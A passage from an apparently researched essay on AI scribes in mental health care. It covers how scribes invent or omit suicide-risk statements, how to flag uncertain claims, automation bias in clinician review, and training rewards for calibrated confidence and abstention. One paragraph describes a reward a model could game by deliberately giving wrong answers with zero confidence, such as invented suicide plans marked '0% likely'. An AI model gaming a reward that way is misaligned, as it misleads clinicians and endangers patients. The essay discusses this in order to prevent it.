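| Confidence level | "Suicidal thoughts: 20% likely." |
| Question to the professional | "She said she doesn't see the point of getting up. Did you ask about suicidal thoughts?" |
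| "Not discussed" | "Suicidal thoughts: not discussed." |

Source labels are the easiest to make trustworthy, because ordinary code can assign some of them. If a quotation matches the transcript and passes the check of meaning, the scribe can label it "said". It should label everything else "inferred" unless the professional supplied it. Only the professional should be able to use "observed", for example to add after the visit that the patient avoided eye contact. Asking the scribe where a statement came from can't replace these labels and checks because, as Roth and Ayers point out, its answer is also generated text and no more reliable than the draft.

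A confidence level looks more precise than it is. The 20% in the table is the chance that she has suicidal thoughts, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the scribe barely heard her, when the chance that she made the remark is close to 100%. Such numbers are also hard to check. If they are well calibrated, about one in five of the statements marked 20% will turn out to be true, but testing this would require knowing which patients really had suicidal thoughts, and many of them would deny it. A reviewer can much more easily check whether somebody said certain words, by listening to the recording. Numbers therefore make more sense for doubtful audio than for what a patient might be thinking.

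A question works only while somebody is available to answer it, and frequent questions are a greater burden, as the earlier calculations showed. If the doctor signs the note without answering, and the transcript shows no discussion of suicidal thoughts, the note should say that they were "not discussed".

Writing "not discussed" directly remedies false denials. Roth and Ayers value a different phrase, "does not endorse suicidal ideation", because it shows that the clinician had suicide risk in mind. They observe that clinicians document what they considered as well as what they discussed. A scribe, however, has no access to what the clinician considered. If it wrote "does not endorse" for every patient who hadn't mentioned suicide, the sentence would be literally true each time, but it would imply that the doctor had considered suicide risk when they may not have. In the invented appointment,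 the scribe should write "not discussed" and leave "does not endorse" to the doctor.

Some doctors will dislike having "not discussed" in a note they sign, since it could count against them if the patient later dies. Roth and Ayers worry about a psychiatrist who assessed the risk properly but signed a note that doesn't show it. The mark helps in both situations if it appears before they sign. A doctor who assessed the risk in some other way can add how they did it, and one who forgot to ask can call the patient.

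### How a system decides what to mark

The simplest method is to run the scribe several times on the same transcript and mark any statement that appears in only some of the drafts. If only one draft in five mentions a patient's plan to end her life, the plan is probably invented. But a model can make the same mistake every time. Roth and Ayers cite an experiment in which researchers gave a leading medical model a cancer case without enough information to determine the stage. When prompted directly, the model named a definite stage in every trial. A stock phrase like "denies suicidal ideation" could well appear by mistake in all five drafts.

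A separate model can instead check each statement against the source. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, tested such a checker on hospital discharge summaries for 52 admissions with a psychiatric diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the summaries into 15,891 events and labelled the timing of each as exact, approximate, before admission, or impossible to determine. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked the result, and human reviewers guided by clinicians reviewed every event.

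The reviewers found 629 errors, of which 608 concerned timing. A model can get labels wrong too, and here the labels were much less reliable than the events. In 175 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro linked a medication or personal detail to the hospital stay when it should have marked it as dating from before admission, and the checker missed 169 of these errors. If a scribe made the same mistake with an overdose from years ago, it would present the overdose as a current emergency.

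The checker had the opposite fault when it assessed prose summaries written from these events. It reported 262 errors, and the reviewers upheld only 39. It still ranked the summaries fairly well by how many errors they contained, with a correlation of 0.77. So a checker's scores can be useful even when its individual verdicts are unreliable, but somebody has to decide which scores should trigger a mark.

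### Setting the cutoff: CARE

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose that cutoff in a way that limits the average error rate. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied them to five kinds of medical and scientific text, including doctor-patient conversations. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 labelled each sentence as supported by the source or not. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scored each sentence five times, giving 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported. CARE flags every sentence whose average score is at or below the cutoff.

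To choose the cutoff, take n labelled documents and count the number k in which at least one invented sentence would escape a flag. CARE uses the lowest cutoff for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the acceptable risk. The researchers set α at 15%. They had 86 labelled documents for the conversations, so inventions could escape in at most 12 of them (13/87 is just under 15%). The extra 1 treats the next, unseen document as a failure. If new documents resemble the labelled ones, the average chance that a new one contains an unflagged invention is at most 15%.

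Omissions need two cutoffs, because a sentence in the source is worth showing to the clinician only if it is both important and missing from the summary. CARE lists 441 pairs of cutoffs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most permissive. It tests whether each pair would miss more than 15% of the omissions in an average document, and stops at the first pair that it can't show to be safe. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that gives the clinician the least to read. This gives 95% confidence that the 15% limit holds. A shortcut that used both cutoffs but tested only the one for importance missed between 19% and 50% of the omissions.

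| Result with α at 15% | Conversations | All five kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Summary sentences flagged | 13.7% | 7.7% to 24.4% |
| Invented sentences caught | 87.5% | 82.9% to 94.9% |
| Documents with an unflagged invention | 12.2% | 5.7% to 12.8% |
| Source sentences shown as possible omissions | 29.3% | 26.4% to 72.2% |
| Omissions caught | 88.7% | 88.7% to 92.1% |

The limits held on average, and flagging sentences was far less wasteful than withholding doubtful summaries, which would have rejected 28% to 84% of all summaries. But the clinician still has a lot to review. In a conversation summary of about 27 sentences, roughly one was invented and CARE flagged nearly four. For long hospital records, CARE flagged most of the source for the clinician to reread.

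The limit also depends on who decides what counts as an error. When two clinicians labelled 46 of the documents, CARE's cutoffs caught 73 of the 83 inventions they marked. For omissions from conversations, the miss rate was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the target. When the researchers added labelling mistakes that matched the errors the checker tends to miss, the share of documents with an unflagged invention rose to 27% for one kind of record. A clinic using CARE would need labelled examples from its own work, preferably labelled by clinicians.

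### Why a general limit says little about risk statements

Suppose a scribe writes 10,000 notes and invents a risk statement in 20 of them. A 15% limit allows unflagged inventions in 1,500 notes, so the system could fail to flag all 20 and still stay within the limit. Even a 1% limit would allow 100. Omissions have the same problem, because CARE counts a document without omissions as a perfect result. If 1% of notes leave out a disclosure, missing every one of those disclosures adds at most one percentage point to the average. Bedi and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to subgroups.

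A clinic could instead set a separate cutoff using only invented risk statements. Say it wants to miss at most 1% of them. Even if the cutoff catches every labelled example, so that k is 0, the formula requires

1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01, and therefore n ≥ 99.

If the clinic sets the cutoff to catch all of 99 invented risk statements, the cutoff can miss the next one only if that statement is harder to catch than all 99. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the hardest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100. With fewer examples, the clinic can't guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% unless it flags everything. If the cutoff misses one labelled example, the clinic needs 199 of them.

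This is still an average over all the sets of examples the clinic might have collected. To be 95% confident that its own cutoff misses no more than 1%, the clinic would need the stricter test that CARE uses for omissions. The chance of seeing no misses among n examples when the true rate is 1% is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

If one note in 500 contains an invented risk statement, reviewers would have to check about 50,000 notes to collect even 99 examples. They could plant false statements instead, but then the limit would apply to planted statements, which may be easier to catch than ones the summarizer invents. Invented abuse may also be harder to catch than invented suicidal thoughts, in which case each would need its own 99 examples. A cutoff low enough to catch every example is of little use if it also flags most of the true statements.

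Fabrications are easier to handle without a score. Risk statements are uncommon in most settings, so the scribe can ask the clinician to confirm every one. This doesn't work for omissions, because any sentence in the transcript could be a disclosure the note left out. A separate limit would be most useful for omissions, and setting one would require at least 99 disclosures that notes had left out.

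### Whether the marks survive, and whether anyone uses them

Readers may not agree on what "possible" means. Paediatricians disagree widely about "reasonable suspicion", a term with legal consequences, and "possible" has no definition. This is a good reason to prefer marks that state a fact, such as "Clinician did not ask about suicidal thoughts", which means the same to everyone.

A more serious worry is that marks disappear as text moves between documents. A coloured label may be lost when somebody pastes the sentence into a referral letter, so the uncertainty should be in the words themselves. Words can be lost too, if a later summary shortens "possible suicidal thoughts" to "suicidal thoughts".

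The *CliniCIRCA* experiment is mildly reassuring about this. Only 21 of its errors had nothing to do with timing. Among those that changed an event's meaning, about half made an uncertain statement definite or added detail that the source lacked. In the researchers' example of lost uncertainty, a question mark became "possible", which many readers would consider a fair translation. However, they don't report how many of the original events were uncertain, so the rate at which uncertainty was lost is unknown. The experiment also covered only one pass. If each new summary kept 95% of the previous one's hedges, about 60% would be left after ten.

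One of the records contained an established diagnosis of bipolar disorder and, from later in the same admission, a psychiatrist's doubt about that diagnosis. Anyone who copied only the list of diagnoses would omit the doubt. Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues want summaries to stay linked to the events they came from, especially where safety is involved, because an invented or misdated event involving suicidality does far more harm than a mislabelled laboratory value.

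Marking uncertainty could also backfire if models began to soften facts that were certain. If a patient says "I've got the pills at home", it is dangerous to record "Patient may have mentioned access to medication". The *CliniCIRCA* errors were mostly towards too much certainty, but the researchers had taken precautions against too little. Their prompt allowed "approximately" to qualify a date but never the event, and it banned sentences such as "the patient was likely admitted". A scribe needs a similar rule that allows "possible" to qualify an inference but not a clear statement by the patient.

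The hardest objection to answer is that busy people ignore marks. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians review 75 summaries, about half of them with CARE's flags. With the flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician or CARE flagged rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. But this includes omissions that CARE flagged even if the clinician did nothing about them. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be chance. They also edited invented sentences at similar rates whether or not CARE had flagged them. However, the study was small and did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag.

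More information in a note doesn't necessarily lead to more care either. Roth and Ayers cite a study of primary care in which notes written with AI scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, yet the patients were less likely to receive psychiatric treatment or other intervention. This may have an innocent explanation, such as scribes recording mild symptoms that doctors used to leave out. Still, the finding counts against Roth and Ayers's proposal to show a label on every field. A scribe could store all the labels but display only those on risk statements and inferences, so that a doctor who sees one has a reason to stop and read it.

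## The case for leaving risk statements to the professional

Quotations and labels help only if a professional reads and acts on them. One response is to leave risk statements to the professional, which can mean two things. Under "draft and sign", the scribe drafts the whole note, including anything about risk, and the professional corrects it before signing. With a "human-only risk section", the scribe leaves that section for the professional to write and drafts the rest of the note.

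Companies that sell scribes have a reason to favour draft and sign. Twofold, one such company, tells its customers that "the clinician carries all the responsibility". Independent researchers often recommend it too. A Veterans Health Administration team compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians and concluded that scribes should produce only drafts for a clinician to review and edit, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. This is sensible up to a point, since the professional was there and has to answer for the note.

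The best arguments for leaving the risk section to humans come from psychiatry. Roth and Ayers's argument for leaving mental status fields blank also applies to suicide risk, since judging that risk depends partly on things nobody said. A psychiatry clinician told Guo and colleagues that the scribe's assessments were "severely lacking", because the job involves "inferring what patients are saying versus what they may mean".

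### What current guidance asks for

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, adopts draft and sign. Anyone who uses a scribe is accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. They must check the notes every time, while a meaningful review is still possible, and correct any errors before approving them. The guidance is for all health and care professionals, so it covers NHS psychologists and psychiatrists. A companion document for organisations, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, tells them to make sure users approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. It also warns that the organisation may still be liable for claims, so signing doesn't make the clinician solely responsible.

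The British Association of Social Workers' *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025) also tells social workers to check output carefully and use their professional judgment, and it calls human oversight essential. But *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, from the profession's regulator, Social Work England, found that some employers banned AI from face-to-face meetings while others encouraged it on home visits. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with social workers found wide disagreement about who is responsible for oversight.

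More specific advice for psychiatry may change this. In May, the Royal College of Psychiatrists announced that it was writing guidance with NHS England, due by September 2026, on using scribes with people who have mental health needs or learning disabilities, or who are neurodivergent (RCPsych, 2026). The College promised advice on practitioners' responsibilities and the tools' limitations, and acknowledged that a scribe may sometimes be clinically inappropriate. The guidance could still support either approach.

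NHS England likewise lets professionals choose not to use a scribe in "highly sensitive conversations". This goes further than a human-only section, because the scribe writes nothing. But the professional has to know in advance that the conversation will be sensitive. In the invented appointment, the doctor asked a routine question and heard about a suicide attempt two sentences later, when the scribe would already have been recording.

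### How well people catch a model's errors

Draft and sign works only if the people who sign notes find the errors in them. The most relevant randomized trial tested diagnosis rather than note-taking. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

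The physicians with error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose suggestions contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points. That is a large effect on people who had just learned to be sceptical of AI. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

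Checking a note is easier than diagnosing a case because the clinician was in the room and only has to remember what happened, but it is also harder because the errors are rarer. The physicians in the trial met an error in every second case on average, while an invented risk statement might appear in one note in 500, or about once every five weeks for a clinician who signs 20 notes a day. Medical Economics (2026) argues that people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, and cites a warning from Australia's health care safety commission that clinicians who use scribes are susceptible to automation bias.

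Other errors are much more common. At the rate Fox and colleagues measured, about six of those 20 drafts would contain at least one verified failure. Some should be easy to spot. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, but the draft included a physical examination that described the rash. Finding mistakes like this gives clinicians a good reason to keep reading, so they may review drafts less carefully as scribes improve. Fox and colleagues audited drafts that nobody had reviewed, so they couldn't measure how many of the failures a signing clinician would have caught.

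There is some evidence that human review works. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But doctors who dictate choose the words themselves, so they can recognize a wrong one more easily than in a summary written by software. Hospitals that use dictation also often have a professional transcriptionist correct the text before the doctor signs it, a safeguard that few users of AI scribes have.

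No published study appears to have planted false risk statements in a scribe's drafts and counted how many the signing clinicians caught.

#### What editing can and can't show

Researchers have measured how much clinicians edit drafts, but the results are hard to interpret. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched. Physicians in the same pilot had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so even careful ones could have left far more than 14.9% alone, though Medical Economics presents the untouched notes as a warning sign. The variation between physicians is more worrying, since some changed an average of 1.9% of the words and others up to 69.3%. Taste and specialty must explain some of this variation, but how carefully they check drafts probably does too.

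In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians added a median of 50 words per draft across 248 drafts and deleted a median of zero. They deleted nothing from at least half of the drafts, so they removed no invented sentences from those. Either those drafts contained no false statements or the clinicians missed them, and we can't tell which from the word counts.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined edits in 200 notes. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% involved symptoms, and only 4.1% changed how certain a statement sounded. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. They compared drafts with final versions, not with recordings, so an error that clinicians left in would look the same as a correct sentence. Only two of the notes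 came from psychiatry.

Employers can also leave too little time for review. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes a manager who wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker said her team had talked more often about how much time the tool saved than about the quality of the records. If a second visit uses up all the time saved, none is left for checking the notes.

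### Which errors a reviewer would notice

An invented suicide plan should probably be easier to notice than a false denial or an omission, but nobody seems to have measured this. Clinicians' editing habits may make false denials harder to spot. Several clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed said that scribes often leave out symptoms a patient denied, and that the clinicians add these denials back themselves. A clinician who expects to see "denies suicidal ideation" in a finished note has little reason to question it.

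In the small CARE trial, clinicians working without flags found only about half of the omissions, but they hadn't been present for the conversations. A clinician who attended the conversation might do better, at least if the visit was recent.

Suppose a service's drafts contain ten invented plans, ten omitted disclosures and ten false denials. If clinicians catch 95% of the invented plans, 50% of the omissions and 30% of the false denials, an average of 12.5 errors remain after review, and 12 of them are omissions or false denials. The 50% roughly matches the CARE trial, but the other two rates are guesses. If the rates are roughly right, review would remove nearly all the errors that could lead to a needless intervention and leave many of those that falsely reassure the next reader.

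The person who signs can miss even a striking error, as happened with the false claim about mushrooms in Rebecca Green's letter. Some errors are impossible for the signer to notice. For example, a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't tell that an interpreter dropped a disclosure. NHS England suggests that when a scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language should check the note.

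### Compulsory attestation

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require AI scribes to include an attestation, a built-in step where the user confirms having reviewed the note. OntarioMD, which supports the province's doctors in using digital tools, had already issued guidelines telling doctors to check scribes' notes manually, but nothing required the scribes to ask for confirmation that they had done so.

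Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation, but committed only to working with vendors to "determine the feasibility" of compulsory confirmation in future procurements. This commitment doesn't cover the scribes it has already approved, about half of which fabricated information in its own tests. Clinics can also buy scribes that Supply Ontario hasn't approved.

An attestation would remind doctors to check and make clear who is responsible. It wouldn't show that anyone had read the note, because a doctor willing to sign without reading would also be willing to tick a box. NHS England suggests ending letters with a sentence saying the text "has been reviewed by the health or care professional" responsible for it. If a template adds that sentence automatically, the sentence will appear whether or not a review took place, which is much the same fault as a false denial.

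A doctor can confirm "I have reviewed this note" without remembering anything about the patient. A more specific question, such as "Did you ask about suicidal thoughts?", would be harder to answer without thinking back to the conversation, and it would directly check for the false denial.

Public trust in AI scribes also seems to depend on somebody checking the notes. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, had 1,102 carers in England each read one of three versions of a fictional social care assessment. They asked whether the process gave the social worker enough information for a fair decision, and subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. The difference was 38.6 points when the social worker took her own notes on a laptop, 42.9 when she checked and corrected an AI summary, and −14.2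 when she used one unchecked. So the carers were content with AI notes if someone reviewed them properly, and a service that offered only a tick-box in place of that review would not have earned their trust.

### More symptoms in the notes, but less treatment

Draft and sign also assumes that professionals stay as attentive when software writes the note as when they write it themselves. The primary care study that Roth and Ayers cite gives some reason to doubt this. *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes the study, which Castro and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They examined notes from 20,302 annual check-ups, 5,076 of which involved an AI scribe. The AI scribes' notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than the others, but 14% of the visits with an AI scribe led to a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription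 or a referral, compared with 17% of the visits with a human scribe or none. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less active when software handles the documentation, much as pilots lost proficiency after autopilot arrived.

The study can't show that scribes caused the difference, because nobody assigned the scribes at random. Clinicians who choose to use a scribe may be busier than their colleagues, or may already have been less likely to treat mild depression. Their patients may also differ in ways that age, sex and other recorded characteristics don't capture. Some of the comparison visits took place in the year before the scribes arrived, so a general change in how doctors treat depression could also have affected the result.

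It is also unclear whether the patients who went without treatment needed it. All the patients had filled in a standard depression questionnaire, and only about 5% had scores indicating moderate or severe depression. Most of those who received a diagnosis, prescription or referral must therefore have scored below that range. The difference of three percentage points amounts to about 150 of the visits with an AI scribe. These could include seriously depressed patients whom the doctor overlooked, or people with mild symptoms who did not need a prescription.

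A randomized trial could separate these explanations, and a large one is feasible. Fox and colleagues cite a randomized comparison of two products that covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, but it measured physicians' experience and relied on a survey to find errors. Until someone runs a similar trial that follows patients' treatment, Castro and colleagues' finding is a reason to worry about inattention but doesn't prove it.

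### Leaving the risk section blank

If only the professional writes the risk section, it contains no scribe errors to catch. In the invented appointment, the doctor would find the space under "suicide risk" empty and have to write something. He might realize that he never asked, and call the patient. He could also add that she looked at the floor while she talked about her brother. If the scribe had drafted the section for him to sign, he might have read "denies suicidal ideation" and moved on.

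But a doctor could also fill in a blank section out of habit, typing "denies suicidal ideation" without thinking or pasting it from the last visit. Nobody seems to have compared how often clinicians and scribes write false denials, so the benefit of leaving the section blank is plausible but unmeasured.

The extra work looks manageable. A 30-word entry takes about 35 seconds to type at 52 words a minute, the speed the emergency department study assumed. That adds up to about 12 minutes a day for 20 patients. In most primary care visits, "not discussed" would be enough. A button that enters the usual denial would save time, but it would bring back the problem the blank section was meant to solve.

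A more serious drawback is that disclosures the professional misses go unrecorded. A patient may say something important while the doctor is typing or looking for a form. Suppose that clinicians notice 90 of every 100 disclosures and a scribe records 80. If the clinician writes the section without the scribe's help, ten are lost. If the clinician keeps whatever the scribe found, and the two miss things independently, only two are lost. Clinicians would have to become so complacent that they noticed only 50 of the 100 before the two together missed as many as an attentive clinician alone.

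This calculation favours the scribe too much, because an indirect remark like "I don't see the point of getting up" is hard for both the scribe and the clinician to recognise as a risk. It also assumes that the clinician keeps what the scribe found. A doctor who didn't hear a disclosure may think it was fabricated and delete it. To prevent this, the scribe has to show the patient's words and let the doctor replay them before the recording is deleted. NHS England's suggested wording for patients says that the recording will be deleted once the professional has checked the notes.

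Leaving a section blank also doesn't keep risk statements out of the rest of the note. The scribe that Guo and colleagues studied drafts four sections: the history, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. It could write "Patient reports suicidal thoughts" in the history, invent a safety plan, or list an overdose among past illnesses. Clinicians told the researchers that it sometimes put information in the wrong section, including a doctor's diagnosis presented as something the patient had said. To keep risk statements out of the whole note, the software would have to recognize every one. It would also remove real disclosures from the history, where the patient's words belong.

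A service could instead leave the judgment to the professional. The doctor would first write the risk entry from memory. The scribe would then show any remarks that might concern self-harm, abuse or threats, quoted verbatim and linked to the audio. Because the doctor writes first, the scribe's selection can't influence that initial judgment, but it can still show the doctor something they missed. If the doctor wrote "not discussed" and the scribe shows a remark about not seeing the point of getting up, the doctor can correct the entry and call the patient that day.

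## Whether models can be trained to treat high-stakes claims differently

A scribe needs a different standard for remarks about self-harm than for the rest of the conversation if it is to show the doctor every such remark without turning a vague one into a finding. A developer could ask for this in the model's instructions or train the model to do it. When researchers have stated in the instructions how serious different errors would be, models have mostly used that information badly. Training has worked better, but the experiments by Damani, He and Moon described below used quiz, science and maths questions. None of them trained a summarizer to treat risk statements differently from other claims, although a scribe company could have done so without publishing it.

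### Stating the costs in the instructions

The simplest method is to tell the model how bad each error is and let it decide when to state a risk. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. The researchers turned the records of 768 women in a public diabetes dataset into short descriptions and asked four freely downloadable models to classify each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low. The instructions said how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They tested 11 ratios, from 20 to 1 in one direction to 20 to 1 in the other, and three wordings of the instruction.

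A model that correctly used the weight given to each error would move towards "high" as missed cases were given more weight, and towards "low" as false alarms were. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both when the ratio of the weights rose from 2 to 20. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both models failed with the other two wordings. In most of the failures, a larger number moved the answer in the same direction whichever error it described. One of the larger models moved towards "low" when the instructions made a missed diagnosis more serious.

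The models' internal activity contained the information they needed. From it, the researchers could estimate each woman's risk about as accurately as conventional prediction software can, and could identify which error was worse under the instructions. The second result is weaker evidence because the two kinds of instruction contained different words. Still, the findings suggest that the models registered both the risk and the relative seriousness of the errors but failed to combine them.

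When the instructions gave no costs, all four models leaned towards "high" and wrongly flagged 51% to 72% of the women without diabetes. If a developer leaves costs out of the instructions, the model therefore applies a threshold that nobody chose.

This is fairly weak evidence about current scribes. The models date from 2024, none of them reasons at length before answering, and predicting diabetes from test results is very different from writing a note. Results from larger and newer models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in maths, science and medicine, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, and let them decline to answer. They almost never declined, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one.

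Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, got a better response from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked 4,326 factual questions and offered partial credit for declining to answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. The models declined more often as the credit rose, but at 75% or 90% credit, all four scored worse than they would have by declining every question. The two studies' results may differ because of the questions they used, since a model may be better at detecting that it lacks an obscure fact than at detecting a mistake in its own reasoning.

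More capable models are not always more careful when a mistake would be serious. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 newer models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models set the penalties by comparing how serious different mistakes would be. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, more than any other model, but Gemini 3.6 Flash got the highest overall score with only 62%. Gemini was more cautious where penalties were high, and it refused 92% of the questions that had no proper answer, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of all the questions had no proper answer, so the benchmark strongly favours caution. Longer reasoning helped four models answer more questions correctly, but it also led them to answer more questions they should have refused.

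Developers may also mistake a model's reaction to wording for good judgment. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. When the instructions set a confidence threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An AI scribe might react similarly to "write 'not discussed' if unsure". Its notes would contain fewer invented risks, which would look like progress, but also far fewer real disclosures.

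Moon's models barely used the threshold even when the instructions stated the probability that an answer was correct, so better probability estimates alone would not have fixed their decisions.

A developer can have the model give a probability and let ordinary code make that decision by comparing the probability with the clinic's threshold. By Moon's account, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models declined to answer about equally often whatever the penalty for errors, but that applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. The clinic can also see its threshold and change it without retraining the model, though the decisions will be only as good as the model's probabilities.

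### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues blame much of the guessing on how developers test models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only help, and developers choose between models partly by these scores. In a preprint of the same work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the researchers propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns an average of

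c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points. This is above zero only when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering, so it should decline. The arithmetic is the same as for the assertion threshold, with a wrong answer in place of a false flag.

The researchers proposed this for tests, not as a training reward, and their formula doesn't separate serious errors from trivial ones. They considered penalties based on real harm impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is weaker for a scribe, which has one job and a fairly short list of dangerous errors. Clinics would still disagree about the ratio, but each could set its own.

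Other researchers have tried the formula as a reward in reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The first attempt to teach one model to follow any stated threshold failed. The model made about as many errors at strict thresholds as at lax ones. *Honesty over Accuracy* instead trained a separate model for each penalty, and argued that a single model lacked the capacity to handle every penalty.

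*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler explanation. The standard training method compares each answer's score with the average for the same question, then divides by the spread of the scores. If a model writes eight answers, of which four are wrong and four are refusals, each wrong answer counts as −1 and each refusal as +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only when the answers to a question include right answers, wrong answers and refusals, which was rare.

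He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for questions with high thresholds, because a few huge penalties could otherwise dominate the training. They trained a small model on 30,000 questions, half maths problems and half requiring several facts. Across eight benchmarks, the model declined about 19% of questions when the stated threshold was 10%, and about 49% when it was 90%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

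One model can learn to follow a stated threshold, at least roughly. But its 81% accuracy was below the instructed 90%, and performance varied widely between subjects. Accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 1 percentage point on factual questions like those used in training, and by 38 points on a test of obscure facts.

Moon had less success with a different training method. The trained model did not consistently follow thresholds that were not in its training, and it stopped declining to answer when one line was added to the prompt. Training on four thresholds instead of two made it answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had set in advance. By contrast, the model from He and colleagues handled thresholds up to 95% after training on none above 90%. The methods differ too much for either result to refute the other. Moon's result is still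 a reason for caution with scribes, because clinics choose their own templates and changing the template changes the prompt.

### Training for accurate probabilities

If code is to apply the threshold, the model needs to give accurate probabilities instead of making the decision itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

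correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. On average, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it does, its expected reward is the square of that chance, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, a model would be rewarded only for the accuracy of its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that it could then earn a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero. A scribe trained this way could fill a note with invented suicide plans and still score perfectly by marking each one "0% likely".

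The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions. They measured calibration by sorting answers into groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. After ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the gap was 37 percentage points. With the new reward it was 3 points, and accuracy was nearly the same (62% against 63%). Telling the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty reduced the gap far less, to 34 points.

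Their training task was also closer to a scribe's work than most quizzes are. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had often removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model therefore had to recognize when the text did not support an answer, as a scribe must when nobody has asked about suicide.

Squared error is less suited to the very low thresholds that matter for risk statements. If the true probability is p and the model outputs q, its average penalty is (q − p)² higher than if it had output p. An output of 60% when the truth is 80% adds 0.04, while an output of 2% when the truth is 8% adds 0.0036, about a tenth as much. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false flag, the scribe should flag any risk above 4.8%, so only the second error changes whether it flags the risk. The reward therefore penalizes large errors most, even though these are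 often not the ones that lead to a missed disclosure.

He and colleagues explain this by showing that the reward is mathematically equivalent to scoring the model's decisions at every possible threshold, with equal weight on each. A developer who mainly cared about faint hints could give more weight to the low thresholds, but the model might then be less accurate about everything else.

### A reward that weights errors by severity

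None of these training rewards distinguishes an invented suicide plan from an invented pet. A simple reward for faithful summaries, the share of claims that the transcript supports, wouldn't either. In a note with 30 claims, one invented claim lowers the score from 100% to 97%, whether it is about a suicide plan or the weather. The model could recover half the loss by adding 30 trivial true claims. Leaving out a disclosure wouldn't lower the score.

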